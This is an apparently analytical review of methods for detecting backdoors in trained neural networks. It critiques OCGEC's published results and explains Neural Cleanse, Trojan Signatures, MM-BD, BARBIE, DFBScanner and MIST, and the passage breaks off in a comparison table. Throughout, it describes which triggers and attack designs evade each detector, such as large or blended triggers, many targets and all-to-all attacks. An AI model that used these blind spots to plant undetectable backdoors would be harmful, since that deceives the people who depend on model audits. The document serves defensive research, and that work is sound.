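On all-to-all backdoors, which have no single target class, OCGEC's AUC was 98.74% for traffic signs and 92.38% for CIFAR-10. One-class MNTD was almost as good on traffic signs, at 97.29%, but no other detector exceeded 78% on CIFAR-10. It makes sense that the lack of a single target class did not reduce OCGEC's performance, since OCGEC does not use the suspect network's classes.

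Jiang and colleagues also tested six larger architectures on CIFAR-10, all with patch backdoors. These test sets were much smaller, with 25 clean and 25 backdoored networks per architecture.

| Architecture | AUC |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92.96% |
| ResNet-50 | 87.52% |
| DenseNet-121 | 90.24% |
| DenseNet-169 | 86.56% |
| MobileNet v2 | 90.72% |
| WRN-22-6 | 94.88% |

The OCGEC paper concludes that its method has "universal application", but its experiments used 200 clean networks of each architecture for training. The results therefore show that a defender can repeat the whole procedure for a new architecture, but not that a detector trained on one architecture works on another.

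### Some of the AUCs may be accuracies

With 128 clean and 128 backdoored networks there are 16,384 pairs, so an AUC can take practically any percentage to two decimal places. Accuracy, the share of the 256 networks labelled correctly, can only be a multiple of 1/256, or about 0.39%. Ten of OCGEC's 15 main results are such multiples, including 93.36% (239/256) and 85.94% (220/256). Two of the ten are 100%, which fits either measure, but if the other eight are AUCs, each had only about a one in 39 chance of matching a multiple. Eleven of the 12 figures for STRIP are also multiples of 1/256.

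Computing AUC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of suspicion scores would produce this pattern, because AUC then always equals accuracy on a test set that is half clean and half backdoored. In the earlier example with three clean and three backdoored networks, the suspicion scores gave an AUC of 89%. A threshold of 0.65 labels five of those six networks correctly, and the AUC computed from these verdicts is 83%, the same as the accuracy.

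These ten figures are probably accuracies at some threshold. They don't necessarily overstate OCGEC's performance, because an AUC computed from the full scores is usually higher. But the other five figures don't fit the pattern, and if the table mixes two measures, comparisons between attacks could be misleading.

The results for the larger architectures look like ordinary AUCs. With 25 networks of each kind there are 625 pairs, so an AUC has to be a multiple of 0.16%, and all six figures are multiples of it.

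### Backdoors or the amount of training?

The most serious doubt about the main results comes from a difference in the amount of training data. OCGEC's clean shadow models were trained on 2% of the dataset, while the backdoored test networks were trained on 50%. Jiang and colleagues report the accuracy of networks trained on each amount.

| Task | Clean, 2% of data | Clean, 50% of data | Backdoored, 50% of data |
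|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 44.61% | 97.37% | 96.63% to 97.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 42.31% | 61.24% | 59.32% to 61.46% |
| Speech | 68.25% | 83.46% | 82.20% to 83.13% |
| Film reviews | 70.62% | 74.36% | 73.62% to 74.69% |

Training a network on more data usually moves its weights further from their random starting values, whether or not any of the images carry a trigger, because the weights are updated more times. If two networks each make ten passes through their data in batches of 100 images, the one with 1,000 images gets 100 updates and the one with 25,000 images gets 2,500.

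How to interpret the test score depends on which group the 128 clean test networks came from. If those networks were trained on 2% of the data, every clean network in the test had little training and every backdoored one had a lot. A detector could then get a perfect score by recognising well-trained networks, without detecting backdoors. Such a detector would be useless in practice, because almost any network worth downloading is well trained and would be flagged.

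If the clean test networks trained on 50% of the data, the amount of data can't explain the results. Xu and colleagues used this design, training all the clean and backdoored test networks on the attacker's 50%.

Jiang and colleagues' description fits either reading. They write that they used 2% of the data to generate 2,048 clean networks for training, and that they tested on 128 clean networks and 128 backdoored ones "with a backdoor dataset generated from 50% of the dataset". The 50% could apply to all 256 test networks or only to the backdoored ones. The accuracy table shows that they trained some clean networks on 50%, but they may have done so only to check that the backdoors didn't reduce accuracy. Their description of the larger architectures is more worrying, because they report using 10% of the data to train clean networks and 50% for backdoored ones, and they mention no other clean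 networks.

On CIFAR-10, OCGEC's AUC is 85.94% for blends and 100% for warps, a gap too large for chance. All the backdoored networks had the same share of the data, so the amount of training can't explain the gap, and something about the attack must affect the score. It could be the backdoor itself or a side effect of the poisoning. The warp attack, for example, uses extra distorted images with correct labels, which changes the training set in more ways than a patch does.

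The AUC also doesn't rise with the gap in accuracy between the two groups. The gap is more than 50 percentage points for traffic signs and about 4 for film reviews, but the average AUC is about 96% for both. This is weaker evidence, because training on 25 times as much data can change a network's weights considerably even when it barely improves accuracy.

The results for one-class MNTD are another clue. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 patches was 65.23% in Jiang and colleagues' test and 63.99% in Xu and colleagues' test, where the clean and backdoored networks had equal amounts of training data. If Jiang and colleagues had compared poorly trained clean networks with well-trained backdoored ones, MNTD's AUC would probably have been higher. This suggests that their clean test networks also trained on 50% of the data, but the inference relies on their figures for the older detectors, some of which are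 puzzling for reasons given below.

The likely accuracies in the main table suggest instead that the clean test networks came from the same group as the networks used to fit the detector. An accuracy of 93.75% on 256 networks means 16 mistakes, so at least 112 of the 128 clean networks passed. If the threshold was the radius of the sphere, those networks lay inside a sphere fitted tightly around networks trained on 2% of the data, which would be surprising if they had been trained on 25 times as much.

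The amount of training is unlikely to be all that OCGEC detects, but it could be a large part. Jiang and colleagues link to their code, and the script that builds the test set should show which networks they used.

Even with a high AUC, the defender may be unable to set a usable threshold. Suppose that the clean test networks were trained on 50% of the data, and that their average squared distance from the centre is 40, against 60 for the backdoored ones. The AUC could be close to 100%. But if the defender fitted the detector to poorly trained shadow models and got a squared radius of 10, it will reject the clean networks along with the backdoored ones. She would need a higher threshold, and she has no well-trained clean networks from which to set one.

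### An experiment that would settle the question

In the simplest test, a researcher would train clean and backdoored networks on either 2% or 50% of the data, with 128 networks in each of the four groups. The total of 512 is a quarter of the number in the detector's training set. The researcher would then score every network with the same trained detector and compare the groups in pairs.

| Comparison | AUC if OCGEC detects only backdoors | AUC if it detects only the amount of training |
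|---|---|---|
| Backdoored 50% against clean 50% | High | About 50% |
| Backdoored 2% against clean 2% | High | About 50% |
| Clean 50% against clean 2% | About 50% | High |
| Backdoored 50% against clean 2% | High | High |

Jiang and colleagues may have made the comparison in the last row, which can't separate the two explanations. The third row is the most direct check because it involves no backdoors. For groups of this size, an AUC between about 43% and 57% would be consistent with guessing, so an AUC well above 57% would mean that the detector responds to training.

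The groups have to match in other respects too. Poisoning by adding copies enlarges the training set, by up to half at a poisoning rate of 50%, so a backdoored network receives more updates than a clean one trained for the same number of passes. The researcher could add an equal number of clean copies to each clean network's training set, and should draw the learning rates and numbers of passes from the same ranges for every group. Jiang and colleagues varied these settings for their clean shadow models but don't report whether they did the same for the backdoored networks. The 2% test groups should also be trained on different images from those used for the shadow models, or a clean network might look normal only because it was trained on the same 1,000 pictures.

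The share of clean networks that fall outside the sphere would also be worth reporting for both amounts of data, because it would show directly whether an ordinary, well-trained network can pass.

### The test set influenced the detector

Jiang and colleagues trained OCGEC for at most ten rounds and decided when to stop partly by its AUC on the test set. They therefore used the labelled backdoored networks in that set both to help choose the final detector and to evaluate it.

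The effect on the results depends on how much the AUC varies between rounds. Suppose a detector's true AUC is 90% in every round and the measured value varies only because the test set is a limited sample. If the ten measurements were independent, the highest would average about 93% with 128 test networks of each kind and about 97% with 25. The bias from this source is probably much smaller, because every round uses the same test networks and the measurements tend to rise and fall together.

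The bias would be larger if the detector improved and then got worse during training, which would happen if the sphere collapsed. A defender who watched only the loss might end up with a detector that performs much worse than the published figures.

It is also unclear whether the team chose a separate point to stop training for each attack. If so, the 15 results come from as many as 15 detectors, each stopped at a point that suited the attack it was tested on. A real defender has to choose one detector before knowing the attack.

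Jiang and colleagues could easily have avoided this problem by stopping training when the loss on clean validation networks stopped improving, or by training for a fixed number of rounds. They list 128 validation networks for each task, separate from the 256 test networks.

### Figures that match another paper's

The table compares Xu and colleagues' results for four older detectors on handwritten digits with Jiang and colleagues' results for the same detectors on traffic signs.

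| Detector | Digits, patch | Traffic signs, patch | Digits, blend | Traffic signs, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 73.27% | 73.27% | 78.61% | 78.61% |
| Neural Cleanse | 92.43% | 91.40% | 89.94% | 89.84% |
| STRIP | 85.06% | 83.59% | 66.11% | 66.41% |
| One-class MNTD | 61.63% | 76.17% | 50% or below | 73.43% |

Both figures for Activation Clustering are the same on the digit and traffic-sign tasks, to the second decimal place. This is unexpected because the digits are greyscale images in ten classes, while the traffic signs are colour images in 43. One-class MNTD's results are quite different on the two tasks.

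The papers also agree closely on the tasks they share. On CIFAR-10 and speech, ten of the twelve AUCs for Activation Clustering, Neural Cleanse and STRIP differ by no more than 0.2 percentage points between the papers. Separately trained sets of networks would typically give AUCs two or three points apart. Both papers report the same attack success rates on speech, 98.66% for patches and 98.82% for blends, even though Jiang and colleagues describe longer patch triggers.

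Jiang and colleagues don't comment on these matches, and the two papers give no way to determine their cause. The matches concern the older detectors and the attacks, so they make OCGEC's lead over those detectors on traffic signs less certain but don't count directly against its own AUCs.

### A warp for sentences

Jiang and colleagues say they applied only the patch attack to film reviews, because text is made of separate words. But their results include two other attacks on film reviews, jumbo and warp. The paper lists a success rate of 98.65% for the jumbo attack, which OCGEC detects with an AUC of 92.97%. Both figures are 100% for the warp attack.

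A jumbo attack on text could insert randomly chosen words. It is less clear how a warp would work, because it relies on colours partway between those of neighbouring pixels, and no word lies partway between two neighbouring words in a sentence. An attacker could warp the lists of numbers by which a network represents words, but would then need access to the inside of the network every time they used the trigger. Jiang and colleagues don't describe this or any other adaptation, and they don't explain how they warped sound recordings, which have one dimension instead of two.

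Leaving out the two unexplained results for film reviews lowers OCGEC's average only from 95.3% to 95.1%, but nobody can repeat an attack without knowing what it was. This omission, along with the two descriptions of the algorithm that come with identical results, suggests that the written account is an unreliable guide to what the team ran.

An independent replication would be more useful than any further study of the published figures, but it isn't clear whether anyone has attempted one. *DeBUGCN*, the closest later method, includes no comparison with the one-class detector.

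### How precise are the results for larger networks?

An AUC measured on a few networks is only an estimate, and a different sample of networks would give a different value. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For *p* backdoored and *q* clean networks, a common approximation, known as the Hanley–McNeil formula, is:

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*p* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*q* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / *pq*

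Here *A* is the AUC. *Q*₁ is the probability that two random backdoored networks both score higher than one clean network, estimated as *A*/(2 − *A*). *Q*₂ is the probability that one backdoored network scores higher than two clean ones, estimated as 2*A*²/(1 + *A*).

The larger architectures have an average AUC of about 90%. With *A* = 0.9, *Q*₁ is 0.9/1.1 = 0.818 and *Q*₂ is 1.62/1.9 = 0.853, while *A*² is 0.81. With 25 networks of each kind:

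SE² = [0.09 + 24 × 0.0082 + 24 × 0.0426] / 625 = 1.31 / 625 = 0.0021

The standard error is the square root of this variance, 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. A 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so a measured AUC of 90% is consistent with a true value from about 81% to 99%.

The differences between architectures therefore mean very little. WRN-22-6 scored 8.3 points higher than DenseNet-169, but the standard error of a difference between two such figures is about 6.5 points. The six results vary slightly less than we would expect from chance alone if OCGEC were equally good on every architecture. Their average, 90.5%, is more reliable, with a standard error of about 1.9 points. The results support an AUC of around 90% for OCGEC on larger networks in this kind of test, but they can't show which architectures suit it best.

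For the main tests, with 128 networks of each kind, the same formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points for an AUC of 95.3% and 2.4 points for 85.94%. OCGEC's lead of about 3 points over the next-best detector on each of the three non-text sets of patches could therefore be due to chance, but its leads of 7 to 12 points on warps are too large to be. These standard errors cover only the choice of test networks. Retraining the detector from a different random start would add variation, and Jiang and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

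### How many alarms would be real?

When backdoors are rare, most alarms are false, even with a better detector than the one in the earlier example. Suppose again that 1% of networks have a backdoor and the detector catches 90% of them, but its false positive rate is 5% instead of 10%. The table shows the result for 10,000 networks.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
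| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 alarms, 90 (15%) are correct. If one network in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct.

This hypothetical detector is about as good as the one in OCGEC's abstract. If the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored networks follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 90% of backdoored networks at a 5% false positive rate has an AUC of 98.1%. The same assumption gives a rough estimate of the share of backdoored networks that OCGEC would catch at that false positive rate in its other results.

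| AUC | Backdoored networks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 98.1% | 90% | 15% |
| 95.3% (average of the main tests) | 77% | 13% |
| 90% (about the average for larger networks) | 57% | 10% |
| 85.94% (CIFAR-10 blends) | 45% | 8% |

The share of alarms that are real changes slowly down the table because most alarms in every row come from clean networks. The share of backdoored networks caught falls much faster. Even at an AUC of 90%, the detector would miss more than four in ten backdoored networks under these assumptions.

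A detector with many false alarms can still be useful. Jiang and colleagues argue that detection should come before any attempt to remove a backdoor, because removal takes a lot of resources and can damage a clean network. In the example with 10,000 networks, an organisation that treated only the flagged ones would treat 495 clean networks instead of all 9,900. About one in 940 of the networks that passed would have a backdoor, compared with one in 100 of all the networks.

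If 100 of 10,000 networks are backdoored and a detector catches 90 of them, it can flag no more than 90 of the 9,900 clean networks for at least half of its alarms to be real. That is a false positive rate of 0.9%, and OCGEC's tests are too small to measure a rate that low. Even if OCGEC had flagged none of its 128 clean test networks, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.9% would take about 330 clean networks with no false alarms, and those networks would have to be as well trained as the ones people download.

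## Which other signs of a backdoor can be measured without a trusted copy?

OCGEC learns what is normal from hundreds or thousands of clean networks, which the inspector has to train herself. She can avoid that work by comparing the classes within the suspect network. If an attacker has chosen one target class out of ten, the other nine show how that network treats an ordinary class. All ten come from the same training run, so the harmless differences between separately trained networks can't hide the backdoor. But nine classes are a small sample, and the comparison works only if most classes are unaffected.

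### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for a class that the network can be made to predict with an unusually small change to its inputs. Making a network label every photograph as a ship normally requires changing a large part of each picture. But if a backdoor makes the network label any picture with a small sticker as a ship, adding the sticker is enough.

The inspector treats each class in turn as a possible target and uses trigger inversion, a search by optimisation for an input change that would act as a trigger. A candidate trigger has a pattern Δ and a mask *m*, as in the earlier formula for patches and blends. The mask can take any value between 0 and 1, so there is no separate setting for transparency:

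*x′* = (1 − *m*)*x* + *m*Δ

For a possible target class *t*, she solves:

minimise over *m* and Δ: Σ ℓ(*t*, *f*(*x′*)) + *λ*|*m*|

The sum runs over a set of clean images. *f*(*x′*) is the network's output for the altered image, and the loss ℓ is small when that output is class *t*. The size of the mask, |*m*|, is the sum of its values, so an opaque 4 × 4 patch has size 16. The weight *λ* penalises large masks, and the program adjusts it during the search so that the candidate makes the network classify more than 99% of the images as *t*.

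The search requires some clean images, as well as the network's weights to calculate how each change to the mask affects the loss. Wang, Yao and colleagues took the images from the training set but found that test images worked about as well.

The inspector now has one mask size per class and looks for one that is unusually small. She finds the median size and each class's distance from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation (MAD), and the anomaly index of class *t* is:

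index = | |*m*ₜ| − median | / (1.4826 × MAD)

If the mask sizes follow a bell curve, multiplying their median absolute deviation by 1.4826 gives an estimate of their standard deviation. The defender flags a class if its anomaly index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose the search produces these ten masks for a digit classifier. Their median size is 59.

| Class | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
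|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 48 | 11 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 55 | 4 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 14 | 45 | **4.34** |
| 5 | 66 | 7 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 58 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 75 | 16 | 1.54 |
| 8 | 60 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 52 | 7 | 0.67 |

The median distance is 7, so the denominator is 1.4826 × 7 = 10.38, and class 4 has an index of 45/10.38 = 4.34. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, its index would be only 2.5, because its own small mask inflates the standard deviation.

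In the original tests, Wang, Yao and colleagues examined six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. In four, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition networks from an earlier attack, with triggers covering 7%. Every backdoored network had a class with an index above 3, and no clean network had one above 2. In four of the six, the true target was the only class flagged. In a network that recognises 1,283 faces, the method also flagged 23 classes that were not the target.

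The search recovers a working trigger, but it may not be the one the attacker used. On traffic signs, the recovered mask was in the same place as the real patch and had a size of 14.7, compared with 16 for the patch. In one of the face networks from the earlier attack, the recovered mask was less than a tenth of the size of the real trigger and in a different part of the image. The search is also slow for networks with many classes, taking 5.2 hours for the 1,283 face classes. A version that finished the search only for the most promising classes and a random sample of the others took 1.3 hours.

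Six networks are too few to measure a false positive rate, and the threshold of 2 looks too low. On a bell curve, 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the middle, so a clean network would have about a 21% chance of containing at least one such class if it has ten classes, and 63% if it has 43. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026) later ran Neural Cleanse on ten clean networks for each of four tasks in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*. It raised false alarms on three of the ten networks in one ten-class task, one in the other ten-class task, one in an eight-class task, and seven in a traffic-sign task with 43 classes. Those rates are close to what the bell curve predicts.

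### Large triggers and many targets

Neural Cleanse depends on the trigger being small. If the attacker in the example had used a larger trigger and the mask for class 4 had size 40, the median and the MAD would not change. The index for class 4 would be 19/10.4 = 1.83, and the network would pass. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that on traffic signs of 32 × 32 pixels, the method stopped working once the white square grew beyond 14 × 14. The limit depends on how large the masks are for the classes the attacker did not target. They could still detect triggers covering 39% of the image on faces, but only up to 18% on digits.

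The method also needs most classes to have no backdoor. Suppose classes 0 to 4 all have backdoors, with masks between 12 and 16, and the other five classes keep their mask sizes. The median falls to 34 and the MAD rises to 21.5, so even the smallest mask has an index of only 0.69. In the experiments, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 traffic sign classes had their own backdoor, and for digits the limit was 3 classes out of 10. The search still recovered a small trigger for every affected class, so a person looking at the masks could have noticed the problem.

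All-to-all attacks are also hard to detect with this search because the trigger doesn't send every image to the same class. The search has to find a change that does, and that change will probably be about as large as in a clean network.

An inspector can instead run the search separately for every pair of source and target classes. Wang, Yao and colleagues found a one-source backdoor in a digit network this way, though it took ten times as much computation. An all-to-all backdoor on ten classes would give small masks for 10 of the 90 pairs. That is few enough for them to stand out, so the same search might find this kind of backdoor, but Wang, Yao and colleagues didn't test it.

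### Trojan Signatures

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, look only at the network's last layer, so they need neither the search nor the images. This layer has one row of weights for each class. The network scores a class by multiplying that class's row by the features *z* that the earlier layers compute from an image. In most networks these features are never negative, because they come out of a ReLU.

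Each training image changes the row of class *i* by:

*η*(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)*z*

Here *η* is the step size, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the image's label is *i* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ᵢ is the probability the network currently gives to class *i*. The change is positive for images labelled *i* and negative for all others. An ordinary class therefore gains weight only from its own images. The target class also gains weight from the poisoned images, which come from every class and still have many of their original features, so its average weight should end up higher than that of the other classes.

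Fields and colleagues sort the classes by average weight and compute the statistic of Dixon's Q test, an old test for a single outlier in a small sample:

*Q* = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

If the largest average is 0.030, the second largest 0.005 and the smallest −0.010, then *Q* = 0.025/0.040 = 0.63. With eight classes, a value above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence.

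They tested this on 174 backdoored and 502 clean networks from the TrojAI programme. For coloured-polygon triggers, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored networks and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Photo-filter triggers were harder to detect. The paper's text says 2% of these backdoors were missed at a false positive rate of 9%, but its results table gives 16.3% missed at the same rate. The introduction's summary, 98% detected with under 4% false alarms, matches only the polygon results. On traffic signs, the method perfectly separated 40 backdoored networks from 20 clean ones.

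The method missed the backdoor in a network that estimates people's ages. Fields and colleagues compared this network with a clean counterpart and saw that the target class's average weight had risen while the other classes' averages had fallen. The rise was visible only in this comparison, because the target class had started with an unusually low average and still didn't stand out from the other classes.

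The score also rose with the poisoning rate (correlation 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters), so a lightly poisoned network is harder to recognise. The test assumes that the trigger works on images of every class. If it works on only one source class, the target's row gains only that class's features. In an all-to-all attack, every row gains from the poisoned images, so no class should be far ahead of the others.

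### MM-BD

Neural Cleanse looks for triggers of a particular form, a mask and a pattern. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, measure an effect that shouldn't depend on the form. For each class they search for the input that the network assigns to that class most emphatically. The margin of class *c* on an input is the network's raw score for *c* minus its highest raw score for any other class:

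maximise over *x*: *g*_c(*x*) − max *g*_k(*x*), over all *k* ≠ *c*

The search starts from 30 images of random noise, adjusts their pixels to raise the margin and keeps the best result. It needs the network's weights but no clean images, and the input it finds doesn't have to be recognizable.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues expect the target class to have by far the largest maximum. Real birds vary a great deal, while the trigger is much the same in every poisoned image, so the network overfits to it. They illustrate the idea with a linear classifier, which scores class *c* as *w*_c·*x*. Suppose that *x* is an image of class *s*, that the attacker adds a trigger *v* to move it to class *t*, and that the trained network classifies every training example with a margin of at least *τ*:

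*w*ₛ·*x* − *w*ₜ·*x* ≥ *τ*

*w*ₜ·(*x* + *v*) − *w*ₛ·(*x* + *v*) ≥ *τ*

Adding the two lines gives *w*ₜ·*v* − *w*ₛ·*v* ≥ 2*τ*. The trigger alone therefore raises the target class's score relative to the source class's by at least twice the margin guaranteed for an ordinary image. This argument compares only minimum margins in a very simple classifier, so it makes a large maximum plausible but does not prove it.

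To decide whether the largest margin is suspicious, the inspector fits a Gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities, to the margins of all the other classes. This is the null distribution, which describes what margins look like without a backdoor. If *H*₀(*r*) is the share of that distribution below the largest margin *r*, and the network has *K* classes, the p-value is:

*p* = 1 − *H*₀(*r*)^(*K* − 1)

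She flags the network if *p* is below 0.05. The exponent accounts for *r* being the largest of several values. With ten classes, a largest margin above 99% of the fitted curve gives *p* = 1 − 0.99⁹ = 0.086, so the network passes, while one above 99.9% gives *p* = 0.009, so she flags it. The test therefore adjusts for the number of classes, which Neural Cleanse's fixed threshold does not do. Leaving the largest margin out of the fit probably makes it look slightly more unusual than it is, even in a clean network.

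Wang, Xiang and colleagues compared MM-BD with Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, using 30 networks for each row of this table. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the correct target class.

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, all source classes | 96.7% | 100% |
| Patch, one source class | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| Blended patch, all source classes | 33.3% | 100% |
| Blended patch, one source class | 36.7% | 86.7% |
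| One altered pixel, all source classes | 36.7% | 100% |
| One altered pixel, one source class | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Clean networks passed | 56.7% | 86.7% |

Of these three triggers, Neural Cleanse did well only on the opaque patch, which it found even with a single source class, better than its assumptions would suggest. It also found every network with a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image and all source classes, while MM-BD found 90% of them. But Neural Cleanse rejected 13 of the 30 clean networks, compared with 4 for MM-BD, which was also about eleven times as fast, at 27 seconds per network.

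MM-BD found all ten networks with Nguyen and Tran's warp. Its results on a clean-label attack depended on the poisoning rate.

| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Networks detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11% | 1 of 10 |
| 1.5% | 65% | 6 of 10 |
| 6% | 88% | 8 of 10 |
| 25% | 94% | 10 of 10 |

The failure in the first row matters little because that backdoor hardly works. The second is more worrying because an attacker may be content with a trigger that works two times out of three. MM-BD also relies on one class standing out, so it should miss an all-to-all attack. Clean networks can cause false alarms if their training set has far more images of some classes than of others, or if they have a natural shortcut that behaves like a backdoor. Wang, Xiang and colleagues suggest that such shortcuts explain the weaker results on point clouds, the three-dimensional scans that some vehicles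 use, where MM-BD found 7 of 10 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 2 of 10 clean ones.

### Newer detectors and a retest of the older ones

In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared the older detectors with their own, DFBScanner, on a wider range of networks. They used 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks, covering twelve architectures and ten kinds of attack.

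| Detector | Backdoored networks caught | Clean networks rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 58.3% | 13.8% |
| Trojan Signatures | 64.1% | 11.4% |
| MM-BD | 38.7% | 21.4% |
| BARBIE | 87.9% | 59.1% |
| DFBScanner | 97.2% | 1.0% |

(The paper gives 45.33% as the total for Neural Cleanse, but its results for the four datasets add up to the 58.3% shown here.)

The three within-network tests do far worse than in their original papers, even though Yu and colleagues chose a new threshold for each test for every combination of architecture and dataset. A competitor's retest calls for some caution, but the result for Neural Cleanse nearly matches the 58% that Pasini and colleagues obtained independently. Trojan Signatures varied most with the architecture. It caught every backdoored GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs but failed on PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18. In two backdoored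 PreActResNet-18 networks, Yu and colleagues found that the target's weights had a longer tail of low values, which pulls the average down instead of up. In an ordinary ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, the attack had raised the target's bias, which Trojan Signatures doesn't examine.

BARBIE, which Zhang, Bai and colleagues published in 2025, also compares classes, but it uses the network's internal features. It reconstructs these features for each class by working backwards through the later layers, scores how strongly each class's features dominate the others, and flags a network if one class is abnormally dominant. It uses clean networks to set the normal range. Yu and colleagues suspect that it rejected so many of their clean networks because they came from different random starts and varied more than that range allowed. If so, BARBIE has the same trouble with natural variation as the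 one-class detectors.

*Checkerboard* (2026) introduces a clean-label attack that needs little poisoned data, and reports that BARBIE rarely detects it. In five runs on 20 backdoored and 200 clean CIFAR-10 networks, BARBIE caught 2% of the backdoored networks and rejected 7.3% of the clean ones. The target class had an average dominance score of about 0.51, well within the range for clean networks.

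DFBScanner extends Trojan Signatures. For each class, it computes 12 basic measures of the last layer, including the mean, variance and length of the class's weight row, its bias, and how far its direction differs from those of the other rows. It adds four comparisons between classes for each measure and two combined measures, for a total of 62. It then averages the most useful ones into a score for each class and compares the resulting profile with the average profile of clean networks. Because it compares whole profiles, it doesn't need a single class to stand out, and in a separate test it detected all 120 networks with all-to-all backdoors. A check takes about a millisecond.

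This detector needs much more preparation than the ones it outperforms. Yu and colleagues chose the measures and the threshold using 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks, which covered the same attacks and architectures as the test. When they left a random half of the attacks out of this preparation, the detector still detected between 88% and 100% of the backdoored networks, depending on the dataset, which is good evidence that it doesn't have to be prepared on the exact attack. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean networks, the false positive rate rose to 4.2%. The weakest results were for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where it detected 66% of the backdoored networks. Yu and colleagues think that when a network ends in several fully connected layers, the anomaly is spread across them and only part of it reaches the last one.

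Another version is for someone who has downloaded a collection of networks and has no labelled examples for setting the threshold. It compares the networks' profiles with one another and flags any that are unlike the rest. When three backdoored networks for each combination of architecture and dataset were mixed with clean ones, it found 51 of the 54 and raised no false alarms among the 382 clean networks. The inspector would need many networks of the same design for the same task, most of them clean, but she wouldn't have to train them.

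### A trusted earlier version

The owner of a network often updates it with new data. If she trusts the old version but not the data, she can examine the update. Pasini and colleagues built a detector for this case, called MIST, which checks whether the update changed the network's internal activity more than a clean update would.

MIST summarises that activity as a spectrum. The owner runs clean test images through the network and selects those the network assigns to a given class. For these images, she records the last convolutional layer's values before the activation function, scales them to between −1 and 1, and counts how many fall into each of a fixed number of intervals. This histogram is the spectrum for that class. It ignores which neuron produced which value, so it doesn't depend on the order of the filters.

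To learn how clean updates change the spectra, she splits the original training data into two halves, trains a network on the first half and fine-tunes it on the second. For each class, she measures the distance between the spectra before and after fine-tuning. She repeats this with 15 different splits, which gives 15 lists of distances, each with one number per class. She then calculates the average list *μ* and the covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how much the distances vary and how they vary together.

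When a real update arrives, she computes its list of distances *x* and its squared Mahalanobis distance from the clean ones:

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

If the classes vary independently, *D*² is the sum of the squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations. For ten classes, she flags the update if *D*² exceeds 29.6, a threshold that clean updates should cross only once in a thousand times. If every class has changed by 1.5 standard deviations more than average, *D*² is 10 × 2.25 = 22.5 and the update passes. At 2 standard deviations, *D*² is 40 and she rejects the update, even though no single class stands out.

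Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on ResNet-18 networks for four tasks, with eight kinds of attack and ten backdoored updates for each combination, or 320 updates in total. They compared it with Neural Cleanse and two other detectors that examine only the finished network. ABS stimulates individual neurons and checks for an abnormal effect on the output, and FeatuRE searches for triggers among the network's internal features. The table adds up their counts, and a few totals fall short of 320 because some results are missing from the paper.

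| Detector | Backdoored updates caught | Clean updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 185 of 319 (58%) | 12 of 40 |
| ABS | 170 of 320 (53%) | 3 of 40 |
| FeatuRE | 202 of 315 (64%) | 6 of 40 |
| MIST | 286 of 320 (89%) | 0 of 40 |

The paper reports an average accuracy of 95% for MIST, compared with 75% for FeatuRE, 73% for ABS and 64% for Neural Cleanse. MIST detected every backdoored traffic-sign network but only 57 of the 80 backdoored networks trained on celebrity faces, where the images vary more.

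Most of this lead probably comes from the extra information. MIST has the old version, its complete clean training set and 15 examples of clean updates, and the other detectors use none of these. Pasini and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but they didn't try a simpler method with the same information, such as subtracting the old weights from the new ones, so we can't tell how much the spectra contribute. They also don't give the training settings for the clean and poisoned updates. If the poisoned updates were longer or used larger steps, MIST could partly be detecting the amount of training, as may have happened with OCGEC.

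The advantage shrinks as the network moves away from the version the owner used as a reference. After one more clean update, MIST still caught 297 of 320 backdoored networks, but it rejected 6 of 40 clean ones and its accuracy fell to 89%. That false positive rate of 15% is far above the 0.1% that the threshold is meant to give. The threshold assumes that the distances follow a multidimensional bell curve, and 15 examples are very few for estimating its shape, especially with 43 classes. The owner can recalculate the reference when she has new clean data, but this requires training and fine-tuning another 15 networks.

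Someone who downloads a fine-tuned network may have the original but rarely has the data used to train it. They could try fine-tuning the original on their own clean data to see what harmless updates look like. Pasini and colleagues didn't test MIST under those conditions.

The last table sets these methods beside OCGEC.

| Method | What the inspector needs | Sign of a backdoor | Known blind spot |
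|---|---|---|---|
| OCGEC | Weights, some clean data, hundreds or thousands of clean shadow models | Graph embedding far from those of clean networks | Blends, on which it did worst |
| Neural Cleanse | Weights, clean images | One class that a very small trigger can reach | Large or blended triggers, many target classes, all-to-all attacks |
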